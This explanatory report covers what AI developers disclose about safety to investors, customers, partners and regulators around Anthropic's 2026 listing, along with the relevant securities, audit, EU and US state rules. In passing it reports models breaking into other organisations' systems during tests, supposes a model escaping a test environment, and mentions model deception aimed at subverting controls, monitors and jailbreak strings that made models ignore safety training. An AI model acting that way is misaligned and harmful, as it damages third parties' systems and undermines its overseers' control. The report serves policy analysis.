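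The law discourages companies from describing an incident that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed the data of hundreds of thousands of users of its social network, and kept quiet about it. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue, because warning that something might happen can mislead investors if it already has. A company that describes a risk therefore has a strong reason to disclose any such incident that has already occurred, if it would matter to investors.

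### After the shares are listed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It raised another $26 billion in a private sale to six technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft. The law would have allowed Anthropic to show these six companies, under an NDA, more than the prospectus contained.

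A listed company must publish regular reports, update its risk factors and announce certain events when they happen. No general rule requires it to announce an AI safety incident. The closest is a 2023 SEC rule that requires a company to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The SEC defined these incidents as ones that endanger the company's own information systems or the information on them. If a model breaks into someone else's system, as Anthropic's did, the victim might have to report it, but on a plain reading of the rule the developer would not.

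The SEC adopted Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") in 2000. If a listed company gives material non-public information to a broker, a fund manager or a shareholder who is likely to trade on it, the company must publish the same information at once, or promptly if the disclosure was accidental. The rule does not cover private companies, nor does it cover disclosure to lawyers and other advisers who already owe the company a duty of confidence, or to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. A listed developer can therefore show its full risk report to one large shareholder under an NDA without publishing any of it.

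Ordinary customers, outside evaluators and government offices mostly fall outside Regulation FD because they are neither market professionals nor shareholders. Some business partners, however, are also shareholders. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power, and each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. A confidentiality agreement lets Anthropic continue technical conversations with them without making a public announcement after each one.

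A shareholder who accepts a confidentiality agreement usually gives up the freedom to trade. In the SEC's view, agreeing to keep information confidential creates a duty not to trade on it, even if the agreement does not mention trading. In 2004 the head of Mamma.com, a search engine company, told the investor Mark Cuban in confidence about a planned share sale that was likely to push down the price. Cuban sold his whole stake, and the SEC brought a case based on this view, alleging that he had avoided a loss of more than $750,000. A judge dismissed the case in 2009 because agreeing to secrecy did not amount to agreeing not to trade. An appeals court revived it without settling that question, and a jury cleared Cuban in 2013. Companies now often explicitly ban trading in the agreement, and some funds refuse inside information because it would prevent them from selling.

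A developer's stock market listing changes what the public can learn from investors' behaviour. Suppose a developer tells a fund under an NDA that a model has escaped from a secure test environment. Before the developer is listed, the fund can decline to invest, which outsiders may notice. Once the developer is listed, a fund that already owns shares can't sell them or warn anyone except the authorities, through reports that whistleblower rules protect. The share price therefore won't reflect the escape until the company announces it.

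Listed companies also make promises in public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the first day of trading, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and not to "bend to either business or political pressure". This sounds firmer than the prospectus, in which, on thezvi's reading, Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators whatever other companies do but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. Courts tend to treat broad assurances as too vague to support a fraud claim, but a false statement that a named model had passed a named test would be much riskier for the company.

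### Can investors stand in for the public?

In May 2026, the month before SpaceX sold shares to the public, a letter asked its investors to demand safety information about xAI. The timing made sense because investors have the most influence before they invest. It is not clear whether any did ask, or what answer they got. SpaceX could have put the information in its prospectus for anyone to read, or in a data room, where only people who had signed an NDA could see it.

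The letter relied on investors wanting roughly what the public wants, and sometimes they do. The theft of model weights would hurt shareholders and might endanger everyone else, and an accident that led to lawsuits or a ban would lower the company's value.

The disclosure model in the previous section assumed that investors pay more for safer companies. But because they can lose only their investment, they will not pay for every safeguard worth having. Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at its offer price if employees' stock awards are included. A new safeguard would cost $20 billion and reduce the chance of a major accident by one percentage point. The accident would do $10 trillion of damage, so the safeguard prevents an expected $100 billion of harm to society, five times its cost. But it prevents an expected loss to shareholders of only $15 billion, even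 if the accident would wipe out the company. Fully informed investors who cared only about returns would tell the company not to buy it.

Let p be the reduction in the chance of an accident, H the harm, V the value of the company and k the cost of the safeguard. Society gains if pH > k, but shareholders gain only if p times the smaller of H and V is greater than k. When H is larger than V, safeguards that cost between pV and pH would benefit society, but shareholders would reject them even with better information.

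Insurance could narrow the gap if insurers charged dangerous developers more, but Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Thezvi points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. An investor choosing between them therefore has no financial reason to consider that possibility.

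Large, diversified funds are a partial exception, because an accident that damaged the whole economy would hurt their other holdings. They might support a safeguard that a shareholder who owns only Anthropic shares would reject. But they would still consider only the damage to share prices, which leaves out most of the deaths or injuries. Many of them also track an index automatically. Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, and funds that follow the index would then have to buy the shares regardless of what was in the risk section.

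Public shareholders who were alarmed by the prospectus and wanted more caution could do little except sell their shares. The seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote either of them. This arrangement may also protect safety from investors who want faster growth, because the trust is supposed to be independent and its trustees have no financial stake.

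The prospectus is written for investors. Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any company's AI could bring a public backlash and new regulation that "could adversely affect our business", as quoted by Boston 25 News. It presents harm to the victims as a cause of harm to shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus because the first contains little about the risks to everyone else.

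Anthropic's legal form partly fills this gap. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, though, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty. The law also requires the company to report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but does not require it to publish the report.

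## What customers and business partners are told

Before letting an AI model read its files, a business usually asks the model's developer how customers' data is protected. The developer normally answers with a security audit, shared under an NDA. The audit covers the developer's computers and staff and contains little about what its models might do. Companies that build products on a model, sell it through their cloud services or compete with its developer can receive other information, some of it about safety.

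### The security audit

The standard document in the United States is a System and Organization Controls 2 (SOC 2) report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for it, and only a licensed accountant may sign one. The accountant examines a company's controls, which are the procedures and technical measures that protect a system. An audit can cover one or more of five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system handles data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy.

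The U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a table based on the AICPA's standards, lists what the reports contain. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period, and describes each test and its result. Both types include the company's own description of its system and a signed statement from its managers that the description is fair.

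Suppose a company requires managers to review every quarter who can log in to its systems. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks that the rule exists and would work if people followed it. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also checks the records from some quarters to see whether managers removed access for people who had left. These tests can miss failures because they rely on samples. If the company forgot to cancel access for 5% of departing employees, an auditor who checked 25 departures at random would have a 28% chance of finding nothing wrong.

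Most SOC 2 reports are confidential, but anyone can read METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025), a Type 1 report on the platform where METR tests AI models. It covers only security, as of 1 August 2025. METR chose that category, identified the risks and listed the controls, and the auditor judged whether those controls suited METR's commitments. The audit excluded the sandboxes that METR's programmers use and the controls at Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform. The auditor's favourable opinion assumes that Amazon's controls were adequate and that METR's controls worked in practice. These limits are ordinary, but a customer who knew only that METR "had a SOC 2" would not know about them.

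The AICPA restricts the use of SOC 2 reports to people who understand the system and its risks, such as customers, prospective customers, business partners and regulators. A reader who doesn't know what the audit excluded, or which precautions customers must take themselves, could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Unlike an NDA, this restriction governs who should rely on the report rather than who may see it. METR posts its report on its website even though the report contains the standard restriction in full. So a developer that keeps its SOC 2 report confidential is mostly choosing to do so, although its contract with the auditor may also limit distribution.

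A company can commission a SOC 3 report to share with the public. According to Bourke's *Explaining the 3 faces of SOC* (2016), it covers the same subject matter as a SOC 2 report but describes the system in less detail and leaves out the auditor's tests and results. Readers can see the auditor's conclusion but not how thorough the tests were or whether any control failed.

In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, stresses that a SOC 2 report is not a certification, because every audit has a different scope. Developers use the word more loosely. Anthropic lists its SOC 2 reports on a help page about the certifications it has obtained, and OpenAI's *Security Measures*, a set of contract terms, refers to "SOC 2 Type II certification audits". A company can truthfully say that it has a SOC 2 report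 even if the auditor reported failed tests or gave a qualified opinion.

### What the portals offer

Developers distribute these reports through trust portals, websites where customers can read or request security documents. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* offers customers who log in a Type 2 report for July 2025 to June 2026, which covers every category except processing integrity. Anyone can read OpenAI's certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. In June 2026, the *OpenAI* page on StackPosture, an anonymous tracker of such credentials, recorded that OpenAI also had a public SOC 3 report and required an NDA for the SOC 2 report.

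Anthropic has both types of SOC 2 report for its commercial products, along with certificates for ISO 27001 and for ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. Customers request copies through its portal. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, has its own SOC 2 report for that service and treats the report as confidential.

| Document | Who can get it | What it covers |
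|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SOC 2 Type 2 | Customers who log in, under confidentiality terms | Security, availability, confidentiality and privacy |
| OpenAI, SOC 3 | Public, according to StackPosture | The auditor's conclusions, without the tests |
| OpenAI, ISO 27001 certificate | Public | Management of information security |
| Anthropic, SOC 2 and ISO 27001 | On request through the portal | Information security |
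| Anthropic, ISO 42001 | On request through the portal | How the company manages its AI systems |
| Microsoft, SOC 2 for Azure OpenAI | Readers who accept confidentiality terms | Controls over the cloud service |

Almost all of these documents are about information security. ISO 42001 comes closest to model safety, since it requires a company to assess the risks and effects of its AI systems and assign people to manage them. But it is a management standard, and a company can meet it without showing that a given model is safe. One update on OpenAI's portal concerns model behaviour, but it links to research OpenAI has already published on using one model to monitor another's reasoning for signs of cheating.

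A customer who signs an NDA gets much better evidence about data protection than the public does. But the customer probably has to rely on the same system card as everyone else to judge whether the model could help someone make a weapon. A very large customer may be able to negotiate for more, but such agreements are rarely public.

Security audits are relevant to one safety question, the theft of model weights, because a thief might exploit the same weak passwords or forgotten accounts that endanger customers' data. How much an audit shows about that risk depends on which systems it covers. OpenAI says its audit covers the infrastructure behind its API and business products, which may not include every research computer that holds the weights of an unreleased model. Similarly, an audit of Anthropic's commercial products could have found no problems in the months when its models broke into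 other organisations' systems, because those failures happened in test environments.

The confidentiality terms also apply to people who have no direct contract with the developer. Salesforce, a business software company, uses OpenAI's models in its products, so its customers may want to check OpenAI's security. Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page lets them download OpenAI's report under terms that bind each reader and the reader's employer. These terms limit use and sharing much as the sample NDA clause earlier does. If a court or agency demands the report, readers must also warn OpenAI before handing it over, where the law allows, so that OpenAI can object. OpenAI can enforce these terms directly. Salesforce attaches very similar terms to Microsoft's report on Azure OpenAI.

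Reports can also be out of date by the time a partner posts them. The version of OpenAI's report that Salesforce posted in November 2025 covered January to June of that year, a period that had ended four months earlier.

Ralph Losey, a lawyer who blogs about technology, tried to describe OpenAI's portal to his readers when it opened. In a comment under e-Discovery Team's *OpenAI Adds a Security Portal* (2023), he wrote that he had received access but had to sign a seven-year NDA, so he could not tell them what he had found. OpenAI has since made some of the material public. But a customer's contractual rights can be narrower than what the portal offers. Under the *Security Measures*, OpenAI promises only to provide "summary details" of its audits and security tests on request, and to say whether it has fixed the problems the tests found.

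### How restricted circulation can hide a weak audit

Some audit firms issue nearly identical reports for different clients, which suggests that they have not examined each client's systems. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman describes reports that are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". Each report looks plausible on its own, so a customer would need to compare it with another client's report from the same auditor to notice the copying. The NDAs forbid the recipients to exchange these reports.

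In the AICPA's peer review programme, accountants from outside a firm check samples of the firm's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that in May 2026 the institute warned these reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 audit is often not enough. If they see warning signs, such as implausibly short timetables, they should compare several audits, often about five, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Reviewers can demand those files, but a customer usually has one report and no right to see another.

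Software vendors that promise a SOC 2 report within weeks, or even hours, are one source of pressure on auditors to do less thorough work. These vendors collect evidence from a client's systems and often refer the client to an audit firm. An auditor who depends on these referrals may not want to delay a report or embarrass the vendor by finding problems. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns accountants about contracts that limit their power to set the scope of an audit, obtain evidence or report deficiencies.

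The AICPA has an interest in criticising fast audits because it represents accountants, some of whom are losing business to cheaper competitors. Pawlicki also says that most companies hire credible firms, and nobody has published a reliable count of bad reports. But however common copied reports are, restricted circulation makes them harder to catch because it limits who can compare one report with another.

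In March 2026 the anonymous writer deepdelver made a much more serious accusation in *Delve* (2026), alleging that Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, produced fake evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for audit firms that simply signed them. IANS, a security research firm, treated the claims as unproven in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), but warned that companies relying on flawed reports could bear the legal liability. Delve denied the accusation, saying that it provides software and templates, that customers can choose their own auditor, and that independent auditors reach their own opinions and write the final reports.

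The accusation against Delve is anonymous, so it is weak evidence about the company, and there is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic used Delve. The accusation is more informative about the effect of confidentiality. Its writer claimed to have compared leaked copies of many clients' reports, which no single client could have done if everyone had kept to their confidentiality terms.

Customers can protect themselves to some extent by checking who the auditor is, whether the tests fit the system, and whether the auditor inspected records or just took the client's word. People without access to the SOC 2 report can check only who the auditor is, and only if the company names its auditor, as it does when it publishes a SOC 3 report.

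Accountants may soon audit AI systems more directly. In autumn 2026 the Journal of Accountancy reported that the AICPA had proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria and was working with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to pilot a separate certification for AI systems and agents. The two organizations expect to launch the certification fully in early 2027. If the detailed results are confidential, customers will have the same difficulty judging how good the auditor was.

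### What European law requires for companies that build on a model

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required the provider of a new general-purpose model to give documentation about the model to "downstream providers", meaning companies that intend to build it into their own AI systems. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. A firm that turns a language model into a tool for screening job applicants would qualify as a downstream provider, but an office whose staff only use a chatbot would not.

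The documentation must give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and help them meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture and size, instructions for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

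The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, includes a form covering these duties. Each item is marked for downstream providers, the authorities, or both. The authorities receive their items only on request.

| Subject | Downstream providers get | Authorities can also get |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | A range for the number of parameters | The number to at least two significant figures |
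| Design | A general description of the architecture | Detailed specifications and the reasons for the main design choices |
| Training data | Type, origin and a general account of how the developer processed it | How the developer obtained and selected the data, and how it looked for unsuitable or biased material |
| Computing power and energy | Nothing | The amounts used in training |
| Use and integration | Acceptable uses, technical requirements and licence | The same |

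The size ranges show how much the split protects trade secrets. The top range covers everything above one trillion parameters, so a developer would tick the same box for a model with 1.1 trillion parameters as for one with 10 trillion. Downstream companies lose little, because parameter counts are a poor guide to how a model will behave in a product.

The omission of safety results matters more. The Act requires a detailed account of evaluations and adversarial testing for models with systemic risk, but only in Annex XI, the list for the authorities. Annex XII has no equivalent item. The company building the job-screening tool therefore has no explicit right to know how often testers got past the model's safeguards, although it is entitled to know which file formats the model accepts.

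A customer could argue that it needs some of this information to understand the model's limitations. Companies that sign the code's transparency chapter agree to provide information that customers need for this purpose or to comply with the law themselves, normally within 14 days of a request. The Act also protects trade secrets and confidential business information, so a developer can object to a request or ask for an NDA. It can also publish the documentation instead, which the code encourages signatories to consider.

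The duty applies whether or not a company signs the code. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both must still give downstream providers the information in Annex XII, but their customers cannot hold them to the code's 14-day deadline.

### Cloud partners

A cloud company that sells another developer's model has more at stake than an ordinary customer and more power to ask questions. It may supply the computers that train the model, own shares in the developer and put its own name on the product.

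The best-known joint safety review body is the Deployment Safety Board of OpenAI and Microsoft. The companies described it as reviewing powerful models, including GPT-4, before either company releases them. Outsiders can't read the board's rules or the evidence behind its decisions, so it is hard to say whether Microsoft could use the board to block a release that OpenAI wanted, or what test results would lead Microsoft to try.

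Two episodes suggest that the review did not always work as described. In June 2024 the *New York Times* reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used the model, then confirmed that some had and that the board had reviewed the work only afterwards.

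In the other episode, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's own directors that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, according to a 2025 report by Keach Hagey in the *Wall Street Journal*. Hagey wrote that Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. Toner could check because she had the authority to ask for the records, which an ordinary customer of either company did not have.

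More terms of this kind may become public as developers list their shares. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must normally file any contract on which its business substantially depends. It may redact immaterial terms that it treats as confidential, so the public copy could still omit a safety-review clause.

### Rival developers

Competing developers have a practical reason to warn one another about attacks. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere used open models to find strings of text that made those models ignore their safety training. Some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and, less often, Claude, even though the researchers did not have the weights of those three models. A developer that discovers such an attack can fix its own model, but its rivals remain exposed until someone tells them.

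The members of the Frontier Model Forum share this kind of information under the agreement described earlier. They are unusually well qualified to judge it, since they build similar systems and can try an attack on their own models the same day. This makes the arrangement useful for fixing flaws, but it is a poor way to hold a developer to account, because each member decides what to report, and one that exposed a rival's carelessness could expect the same treatment in return. Developers outside the forum, such as xAI and Mistral, may not receive the warnings at all.

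In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic took a more public approach. Each tested the safety of the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published the results. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in some factual accuracy tests, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes. Each company had a commercial interest in finding faults in the other's models, and its choice of tests could favour its own. Outsiders could take this into account because the results were public.

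## What the law makes public and what goes only to regulators

Developers show safety documents to investors and customers to attract investment and sales, but governments can require the documents by law. Since January 2026, California has made the largest developers publish some safety documents and send others to the state in confidence. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in stages from January 2027, and European Union officials can see far more than the public does. All four jurisdictions let developers keep trade secrets out of what they publish. They differ most in whether anyone outside the company sees the full text.

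### One developer's documents in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer about to release a new model might have a safety framework, a 200-page risk report on the model, an assessment of the models that only its staff use, and a file on a recent incident.

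The company must publish its framework on its website. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including risk thresholds, outside evaluation, the security of unreleased model weights and the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a developer that drops a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, must now explain why publicly.

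The company can keep the risk report private, but when it releases the model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card containing these summaries is enough. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. The summaries can therefore leave out a danger that harms people one at a time, however many it harms in total.

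The company sends a summary of the internal assessment to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office must limit access to the summary to staff who need to know its contents. Journalists can't obtain it through a public records request, because the law exempts it.

The incident file may not go to anyone, because the law requires reports only of a "critical safety incident" and defines the term narrowly. The company must report such an incident to the same office within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Deception by a model can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it was aimed at subverting the developer's controls, materially increased catastrophic risk and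 occurred outside a test designed to provoke it.

On a plain reading, California's AI safety law probably did not require Anthropic to report the break-ins described in its prospectus, even in confidence. There is no report that anyone was hurt, and Anthropic concluded that the models had not tried to evade oversight.

From 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report that anonymizes and aggregates the incidents it has reviewed. The law covers so few companies that a summary vague enough to hide their identities may also leave out most of what happened.

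### Who checks a redaction

SB 53 permits redactions that are "necessary to protect" a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the missing text for five years. If the framework listed the patterns that a monitor looks for, the published version might contain this invented note:

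> [Two paragraphs removed. They list the patterns that trigger a human review, and an attacker could use them to avoid one. Ground: cybersecurity.]

A reader of this note knows how much is missing, what it was about and why the company removed it. A note containing only the word "confidential" would probably break the rule, but the law sets no minimum level of detail.

The California Legislature did not assign anyone to review redactions, and companies don't have to file the full text with the state. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, and because of the five-year rule, the original should still exist if a court asks for it. But the attorney general would need some reason to suspect a redaction without having seen the text it covers. An employee might provide one, under protections described in a later section. The maximum penalty is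 $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

The rule also applies only to redactions, and a company can withhold a lot without redacting anything. Suppose the risk report says that a monitor caught 95 of 100 simulated attacks and spends 20 pages on the five it missed. The company can leave those pages out of its summary without marking the gap or giving a reason, and this clause doesn't require it to keep the text.

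The law limits such omissions mainly by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. As with the securities rule described earlier, a half-truth about the monitor would probably break the law, but leaving out the test altogether usually would not.

The enacted version of SB 53 omits two requirements that appeared in earlier drafts. A committee of the California State Assembly had added one, which would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in a critical incident. The other would have required annual independent audits from 2030, which would have given an outsider a reason to read the full documents.

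Companies also object to the redaction rule. Developers often hold other firms' information under NDAs, and Martinez (2025) notes that the right to redact covers only published documents. A developer might therefore have to include a supplier's secret in a confidential filing. The risk seems modest, since the state receives summaries and NDAs commonly allow disclosures required by law.

### New York and Illinois

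Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's law closely and uses almost the same words about redaction. Unlike California's law, it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, and requires them to get the state's agreement to depart from quarterly risk summaries.

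The law creates an office, now called DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services. The office can add reporting and publication rules, and could, for instance, require developers to send it their frameworks. Unredacted copies would let New York check the redactions, but the law leaves open whether DIGIT can demand them.

DIGIT is new and small. In September 2026 it announced its first full-time hire, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that by late November the state had opened a registration portal and set the deadline for risk summaries at 30 days after each quarter ends. It also reports that the attorney general had by then announced an AI enforcement unit.

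DIGIT will also have help from a new $55 million research centre at Binghamton University. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* says the centre will help review the safety frameworks that companies submit. If the centre receives only the published versions, it can judge whether a framework is clear and covers the right subjects, but not whether the company had good reason to remove a paragraph.

An earlier New York bill would have let state officials ask to see a developer's unredacted safety protocol. Mondaq, a legal news site, described the state's December 2025 law as also requiring an annual independent audit. The amended text has neither of these stronger checks.

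Illinois kept the audit requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. (The Paypers gives the start of 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later.) The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company chooses the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result.

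The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law and assess the company's internal controls. It also lists the people who did the audit and the kinds of information they saw. Only the auditor and the company are certain to have the full report. Within 30 days the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If these officials ask for the report, the company must grant them access "with redactions".

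A separate clause exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from freedom of information requests. Legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one, perhaps during an investigation, but gave them no routine right to it. The Illinois General Assembly therefore let a private auditor see more than the state's own enforcers routinely can.

The audit is still the best check on redactions in the three states. The auditor has to judge whether the company complied with the whole section on frameworks, including the redaction rule, and so should report an unjustified redaction. But the company then redacts the auditor's report. If the auditor can't explain a finding without revealing the disputed trade secret, readers may learn that the company broke the rule but not how.

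The company may also make the auditor work on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. Capitol News Illinois reported that lawmakers added protections for proprietary information after several groups, including Anthropic, raised concerns. These restrictions make sense for the design of a monitor, but an auditor who has read a long risk report without taking notes will find it hard to defend a criticism that the company disputes.

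| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Public receives | Framework and summaries of risk assessments, with redactions | The same, with a more detailed framework | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
| State receives in confidence | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk | The same | The same |
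| Outsider with a right to the unredacted documents | None | None, unless DIGIT adds a rule | The auditor |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Could trade secrets defeat these laws?

Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, argued that the exception for trade secrets could defeat the purpose of these laws. Almost any information can qualify as a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and the secrecy makes it valuable. In AI, this can include training data, failed experiments, the fact that a company is working on some capability, and the way it tests for danger. If a developer invents an efficient safety test that rivals could copy from the basic idea alone, the developer could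 lawfully redact the whole test, and the public could not tell whether the test was any good.

Companies may also claim trade secrets that would not survive a challenge. The status of a secret is often settled only in court, so until then a company has every reason to redact anything that might qualify. Hattingh proposed two remedies:

- A developer could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. Other grounds, such as public safety, would still be available.
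- The developer would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could object. The developer could then answer, or suggest another way to give the public the information.

He was writing in September 2025 about draft bills in four states, including Michigan. Except in California, the drafts let the attorney general request an unredacted safety protocol, but the final laws in New York and Illinois don't. None of the three enacted laws includes his public-interest limit.

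The enacted laws are also a little stricter about redaction than the drafts as he described them. Those drafts let developers redact whatever they considered necessary, while the laws allow only redactions that are necessary, so a court could find that the company was wrong. The drafts also required specific details of tests and results, but the final laws mostly require a description of the company's approach and summaries of its findings. A company that can write its own summary rarely needs to redact anything. The larger risk now is probably that companies will leave information out, which neither of his remedies would address.

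The companies have a good case for some exemption. Rivals might copy their methods, and a state office that collected every developer's unredacted documents would attract hackers. Reviewing each redaction before a product is released could delay the release, though a later review would not. Hattingh accepts that AI companies have extremely valuable secrets, and his proposal leaves the first decision to them.

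The exemption also protects the laws from a constitutional challenge. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides while the agency was promising to keep such data secret. The court held that publishing that data later would be a taking, because Monsanto had reasonably relied on the promise. Publishing data that Monsanto submitted when no such promise applied would not be a taking.

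Lower courts have sometimes gone further. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products. No one had promised Philip Morris secrecy, but the court thought the company could expect it because American law had traditionally allowed such secrecy. Hattingh fears that unconditional exemptions will create the same expectation in AI, making a stricter law harder to defend in ten years. It is uncertain how far a court would accept this argument, since an exemption in a recent statute is weaker evidence of such an expectation than an explicit promise or a long tradition. But adding a public-interest limit now would have few drawbacks and remove the doubt.

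### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover where the data came from, how the developers processed it, when they used it, and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted material. The law applies to models released since the start of 2022 and makes no exception for trade secrets.

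OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries. xAI sued, claiming that the law would destroy the value of its secrets, force it to speak in violation of the First Amendment and leave it unsure how to comply. It argued that its choice and use of datasets give it a competitive advantage, and that it protects this information with security measures and confidentiality agreements. It also argued that the public would find the details largely unintelligible.

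In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) is sceptical of xAI's property claim. The first version of the claim is that the state would be seizing xAI's property outright, and Hattingh knows of nobody who has won a trade-secret case on that theory. The second is that the law interferes with the property so much that it amounts to a taking. To decide that, a court weighs the economic damage, the public purpose and what the company could reasonably have expected.

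The damage to a company depends largely on how general its summary can be, since it can say that it filters its data without revealing the filter. Disclosure serves some public purpose because training data has some bearing on safety. It can help outsiders judge whether an attacker could have planted harmful material in a model's training, or whether a model scored well on a test because the questions were in its training data. As for what companies could expect, xAI said it had no warning of the law until it had operated for a full year. Hattingh replies that no tradition protects summaries of AI training data and that California already requires disclosures about products from cookware to pesticides.

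xAI's position is stronger on older models. California can argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, which a company is free to refuse. But a company can't go back and decide not to have offered a service in 2022.

In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on. The judge accepted that details of datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown that its own datasets, or its ways of cleaning them, were unusual. The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional, but it suggests that a company can't defeat a disclosure law by claiming in general terms that it has secrets. Under SB 53, a company can redact a document on roughly that basis.

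Hattingh thinks safety disclosure laws should be easier to defend than AB 2013, because preventing mass casualties is a more important purpose than informing consumers about training data, and because the safety laws already exempt trade secrets.

### What European officials can see

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. They do not have to publish safety test results, which go in the documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

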